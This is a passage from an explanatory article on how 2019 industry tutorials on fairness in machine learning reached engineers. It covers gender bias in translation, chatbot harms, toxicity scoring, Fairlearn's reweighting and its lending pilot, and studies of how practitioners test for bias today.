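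Large language models show the same bias when they translate. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate to translate 1,827 sentences about people's occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. The translations systematically favored masculine forms. Spanish uses the masculine for a person of unknown sex, so some of these translations follow ordinary grammar. Newer models have appeared since, so the size of the bias may have changed.

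First-person text gives a cleaner test, because the writer has a sex even when the text doesn't show it. "I bought this" has masculine and feminine forms in Russian and Serbian. In *GENDER1PERSON*, Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025) ran 1,000 Amazon reviews through 40 systems for Russian and 35 for Serbian. Only 15 of the reviews stated the writer's sex, and 14 of those writers were women. The systems nevertheless used masculine forms for the writer in about two-thirds of the translations and feminine forms in under a third. No system favored feminine forms overall.

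Seven systems for each language, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in both, were roughly balanced overall. But when Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski broke the results down by product, they found that these systems were also biased, in different directions for different kinds of goods. A translation system that made every buyer of tools a man and every buyer of baby products a woman could get a perfect overall score. Gender Shades exposed the mistake of relying on overall accuracy figures, and people can easily repeat it with an overall gender score.

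Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation into English from six genderless languages and reported accuracy of 22.8% for Google Translate and 35.4% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. These scores are low partly because, where the source left the gender open, the reference answer used "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. GPT-4 got about 89% of the sentences right where logic determined the pronoun, and almost none of the others. Bias is clearer in the sentences about leadership and professional success, where both systems chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

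Zahraei and Emami also retrained an older open model on their sentences, which raised its accuracy to 87.6% but slightly lowered its general translation quality. Part of the accuracy gain must come from learning to write "one", an answer the other systems had not been trained to give.

Training seems able to reduce the problem. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) compared three related models on English sentences in which "he" or "she" reveals a worker's sex. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the Italian translation was right for both pronouns. Llama 2 got 13.1% of pairs right. A version with extra training on translation data did no better, at 12.3%, but further training to follow translation instructions raised the score to 36.7%. Accuracy on women rose from 22.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy on men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%.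 These are small, old models, and even the best got most pairs wrong, although the pronouns revealed the worker's sex.

In 2018 Google needed a special classifier to recognise gender-neutral queries. Recognition now looks like the easier part, since *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) reports that language models reliably detect when a translation should be neutral but often produce a gendered one.

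### Google Clips and Google Assistant

The tutorial also covered Google Clips, a small camera that automatically chose which moments to record, and Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. The developers of Clips built test sets balanced by gender and skin tone to compare its performance across groups. A comprehensive test like this, run before the products went on sale, would have caught the errors that Gender Shades found in them. The Google Assistant team ran stress tests for harm to users before every launch, which is closer to adversarial testing.

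For Clips and Assistant, the slides contain only the companies' own claims that they tested the products, with no results and no information on whether testing ever delayed a launch. LinkedIn, by contrast, published an experiment that outsiders can scrutinize.

### Conversational agents

A chatbot can produce almost any sentence, so its developers can't list and check every possible output. It can also affect people who never use it, including those it talks about, those who see a shared conversation, and those at the company who are responsible for it.

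The tutorial distinguished functional harms from social harms. A functional harm occurs when the bot works worse for some people, for instance because it misunderstands their dialect or doesn't recognise their names. Social harms include insulting a user, repeating a stereotype about a group and encouraging dangerous behaviour.

A list of forbidden words isn't enough to prevent a chatbot from causing social harms. The slides show this with the sentence "I'm not a fan of [X]", which contains no offensive words. It is harmless if X is a film, but insulting if X is a religion or an ethnic group. The developers could also forbid the names of groups, but this would cause a functional harm, because the bot couldn't answer a Muslim user who asks about Ramadan.

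Developers at the time commonly trained chatbots on pairs of messages and replies. The tutorial recommended removing offensive text from the replies, which the bot learns to imitate, but keeping it in the messages, which the bot learns to answer. Users will send abusive messages, and a bot trained without examples of abuse may respond cheerfully or agree with them.

The slides also point to ten guidelines that Microsoft published for developers of bots in 2018. Developers should:

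1. define the bot's purpose, and take special care if it will support important decisions;
2. tell people that they are dealing with a bot;
3. hand the conversation to a human when it exceeds the bot's abilities;
4. respect cultural norms and guard against misuse;
5. make the bot reliable;
6. make it treat people fairly;
7. respect users' privacy;
8. keep their data secure;
9. make the bot accessible to people with disabilities;
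10. accept responsibility for what it does.

A team can act on the first three immediately, but it would need the rest of the tutorial to work out what "Treat people fairly" means.

Researchers now regularly measure one of these harms, offensive output, and for years they did much of this with Perspective. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They argue that this filtering removes too much text by and about the groups Perspective over-flags, which leaves models worse at understanding those groups. Functional harms get some attention too. Murillo and colleagues tested whether translations into Basque were worse when the text was about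 women, and found that they were slightly worse in some models.

The offensiveness scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Perspective judges a short text without the conversation around it, so a bot's "yes, I agree" gets the same score whatever the user has just proposed. Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the service without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark, although the models themselves had not changed.

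## How the lessons reached engineers

Bird and her co-authors could have changed engineers' work through the software they recommended and through people who reused their teaching. There is some evidence of both, but not much, and some developments that look like results of the tutorials began before them.

### Building fairness into training

LinkedIn preferred to correct a model's results after scoring, but the slides also describe ways to change the training itself. Training normally adjusts a model until it makes as few errors as possible on past examples. A correlation penalty gives it a second aim:

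quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × |correlation between prediction and group|

The team chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up to reduce the correlation between scores and groups. If the team mainly wants to avoid false positives, it can measure that correlation only among harmless examples. A comment filter would then learn to give harmless comments about gay people roughly the same average score as other harmless comments.

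Two groups of comments can have the same average score and still be treated differently, though. Suppose all the harmless comments about gay people score 0.5, while half of the other harmless comments score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation is zero. But a site that removes comments scoring above 0.4 would delete all the harmless comments about gay people and only half of the others.

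Constrained training targets error rates directly. The team sets a rule, for example that false positive rates may differ by at most two percentage points between groups, and the algorithm searches for the most accurate model that satisfies it. A common approach is to raise a penalty while the model violates the rule and lower the penalty once the rule is met. Most training relies on many tiny adjustments, but an error rate changes in jumps, whenever an example crosses the threshold. Engineers therefore train on a smooth approximation and check the real error rate separately.

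Either way, engineers have to alter the training procedure, and they need to know which group each training example belongs to.

### Fairlearn

Fairlearn, a free Microsoft toolkit that the presenters showed at KDD, lets engineers keep the learning algorithm they already use. Suppose a lender's model rejects too many men who would have repaid. Fairlearn gives those men's records more weight, which makes rejecting them count as a bigger mistake, then runs the same algorithm again. If a gap between men and women remains, it changes the weights and repeats. According to Microsoft's 2020 white paper *Fairlearn*, 10 to 20 rounds produce a model that satisfies the chosen fairness constraint. Training requires data on applicants' sex, but the finished model can be used without it.

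Bird wrote the white paper with Miroslav Dudík, Hanna Wallach and Kathleen Walker. Azure Machine Learning, whose responsible AI tools she led, was due to add Fairlearn in June 2020. But Microsoft credits her research colleagues with many of Fairlearn's capabilities, and Dudík is listed in the white paper as the toolkit's technical lead. Bird is not among the six maintainers who wrote the project's 2023 paper, *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues). Her part seems to have been turning research code into a product and explaining it to customers. The tutorials publicised Fairlearn but did not inspire it, since its code dates from 2018.

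Fairlearn's early history supports the complaint in the tutorials that much fairness research was of little practical use. The toolkit began as code to accompany a research paper on repairing yes-or-no classifiers. When some of the researchers took it to industry, they found that few teams needed that repair. Many had models that ranked things or predicted quantities, and most first needed a way to find out whether they had a problem. Microsoft therefore made assessment a central part of the toolkit.

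### What happened to the loan applicants

The best-known use of Fairlearn is a pilot by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, on a model for automated lending decisions. Microsoft reported that the rates of favourable decisions for men and women differed by 15.3 percentage points before EY applied Fairlearn and 0.43 afterwards. Microsoft said that EY had preserved overall accuracy, but gave no accuracy figures and didn't say whether any bank used the resulting model.

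A white paper from the two companies gives a fuller example, with a different measure. Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, trained a model on 70% of a set of more than 300,000 loan applications and tested it on the rest. About 8% of the applicants had defaulted. The model never saw the applicants' sex, but it still made different mistakes about men and women:

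| Mistake | Original model | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects women who would repay | 27% | 32% |
| Rejects men who would repay | 35% | 33% |
| Approves women who would default | 37% | 32% |
| Approves men who would default | 31% | 33% |

The largest gap between the sexes fell from eight percentage points to one, and the lender's costs did not rise by a statistically significant amount. This is a good result by the chosen measure, but the gap among reliable borrowers closed mainly because the new model rejected more women, and only slightly because it rejected fewer men. The reliable women who lost loans might not see the change as an improvement. Women who would have defaulted also received fewer loans, which Dudík and colleagues would count as a benefit, since a default can ruin someone's credit or bankrupt them.

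The cost result also depends on the assumption that a default costs the lender 11.5 times as much as turning away a good customer. Dudík and colleagues considered this ratio realistic, but they also chose it because it simplified the formula.

Fairlearn can also set a separate approval threshold for each sex, which worked about as well in this example. This is a form of post-processing, like LinkedIn's reordering. According to the white paper, it would be illegal under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act because the lender would use sex in its lending decisions. Reweighting avoids using sex in those decisions, but lawyers still disagreed about whether a lender may use it during training.

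### The toolkits today

Fairlearn is still active. In 2022 it had 1,200 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), and volunteers from outside Microsoft helped maintain it. By late 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *fairlearn* page showed 2,110 stars and 141,604 downloads in a month. Automated systems often download a package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much smaller. The latest release on piwheels' *fairlearn* page is version 0.14.0, from June 2026. The developers have removed the interactive dashboard that Microsoft promoted in 2020, according to the changelog on Safety CLI, and users now plot the results themselves.

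IBM's comparable toolkit, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), was meant to be broader, combining a comprehensive set of bias measures and repair methods in one package fit for industry. According to the tutorial's slides, it suits only a narrow set of problems. Toolkits like these work best when a model makes a clear decision about each person and the team knows their demographic group, as with loans. They offer little help when a translation system renders every doctor as male. Microsoft describes a similar limit in Fairlearn, which cannot directly repair stereotyping or insults.

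### A successor, a lecture and 52 citations

The clearest direct trace of the 2019 tutorials is "Responsible AI in Industry", a tutorial that Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Ben Packer, Mehrnoosh Sameki and Nashlie Sephus taught at four conferences in 2021, reusing material from 2019. All but Sephus had presented at least one of the 2019 tutorials. Kenthapadi had moved from LinkedIn to Amazon, where Sephus also worked. The new tutorial kept the format of company case studies but divided the time between fairness, privacy and explaining models' decisions, according to its ICML abstract.

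Some of the material stayed in use after it was out of date. *Responsible AI and ModelOps in Industry* (Kenthapadi, 2022) still opened with Gender Shades and its error rates of 20% to 34% for darker-skinned women, even though the companies had replaced the services behind those figures by August 2018.

The tutorials also reached at least one university course. Wood-Doughty and Pardo credit Bird and her co-authors on two slides of *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics*, a lecture for a 2021 machine-learning course at Northwestern University. They took most of the lecture from a different industry tutorial.

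As of April 2026, the scholarly registry Crossref listed 37, 11 and 4 citations for the three tutorial papers. These counts are modest and mostly reflect what researchers read. Attendance figures would better measure the tutorials' reach among engineers, but none appear to be public.

### The rival tutorial

Researchers at Microsoft, Spotify and two universities taught the tutorial that Wood-Doughty and Pardo preferred. They presented it in January 2019, shortly before Bird's first session, at FAT\* (now FAccT), the main research conference on fairness. In *FAT\* 2019 Translation Tutorial*, Cramer, Holstein and colleagues (2019) promised lessons from interviews and surveys as well as from the organisers' experience.

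The research behind *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*, by Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, began with product managers from six teams at one large company. The researchers then interviewed 29 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies and surveyed 267 people anonymously. They reported that 73% of the respondents who had tried to fix a fairness problem had collected more data, while academic work mostly took the data as given and tried to improve the model. They also found that 62% of respondents wanted help working out which groups to check.

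People interviewed described gaps in knowledge and data that make that hard. One engineer could spot a wrong picture of Beyoncé but did not know what a particular Taiwanese celebrity looked like. A team that scored students' work needed examples of African American students with high marks, which its data rarely included. Another team had no records of sex or ethnicity, so it guessed both from names and internet addresses.

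Anonymous interviews have an advantage over company-approved case studies because people can describe failures. Bird's tutorial gave more detail on how particular products worked. An engineer could learn from either, so it is very hard to credit one of them with a later change. Dudík and Wallach helped organise the FAT\* tutorial and then wrote the Fairlearn white paper with Bird. The white paper's emphasis on assessment could easily have come from the interviews.

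### What engineers do now

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough account of current practice, reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that before 2022 practitioners generally knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and many had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one often did so after a public scandal or because one colleague cared about fairness. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing procedures and practitioners who use the toolkits to audit products.

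This is probably a real change, but the review can't show how large it is. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two were controlled experiments. Some recent studies interviewed fairness specialists, who would naturally report more testing than ordinary engineers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began. A study by Vaast avoids the problem of changing samples by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a shift in attitude toward taking AI ethics seriously, but not necessarily a change in testing.

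Ordinary software firms may be further behind. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a 1,200-employee South American company whose projects included facial recognition and sign-language translation. Some teams tried their systems on people with different skin tones or reduced mobility, which resembles the targeted tests Bird and her co-authors taught. But the teams mostly improvised, and the company's professional testers played a small part.

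One participant said the team checked accuracy, recall and precision to make sure there were no apparent biases. These measures can reveal differences between groups only if the team calculates them separately for each group, as Gender Shades had shown in 2018, six years before the interviews.

 

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) found a similar pattern in 26 interviews covering projects in 23 countries. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but their participants came from very different places.

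Lack of knowledge is one of the most common obstacles. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that even people responsible for fairness work lack expertise or training. Some practitioners couldn't explain how equal opportunity differs from other fairness measures. Others deleted the column for sex and assumed this removed the bias, or ran every measure in a toolkit and used the results to justify the model. In such cases, a toolkit can make things worse by making a bad decision look careful.

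Engineers also have trouble with the software. *Bita* (2025), which presents a chat assistant for fairness testing, says that adoption of existing tools remains limited because of broken dependencies, thin documentation and the expertise the tools require. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners and concluded that toolkits needed to be easier to use and to support more kinds of model.

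Better software would not make employers give fairness a higher priority. More than 120 studies in the review also describe weak support from employers, and participants in the South American study said that pressure for quick results kept them from investigating bias. Generative AI has made the work even harder, because practitioners struggle to define a fair output for a system that can write almost anything.

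### Bird's own account

In 2020 Bird told Microsoft that her interest in the subject began with a problem selling software she worked on in the mid-2010s. The software learned by experimenting on users, for example by showing them different news stories. Potential customers wanted to use it for job interviews and insurance claims, and she began to ask whether it was ethical to experiment in those settings at all. The tutorial's first step, deciding what a product is for, leads to the same kind of question.

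She also said that a developer can understand what fairness means well and still not notice that a model works worse for one group. Her example of a fair model predicted who would become seriously ill with COVID-19. Men were known to face a higher risk, so a model that never rated men as high-risk "would be terrible". Equal predictions for both sexes would be the wrong goal in that case, which is why the tutorial asked teams to choose a definition of fairness for each product.

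Bird didn't mention the tutorials in that interview, and the white paper doesn't cite them. Its warning that no software tool will "solve" fairness resembles what she and her co-authors had taught the year before, but Dudík and Wallach had been teaching it too.
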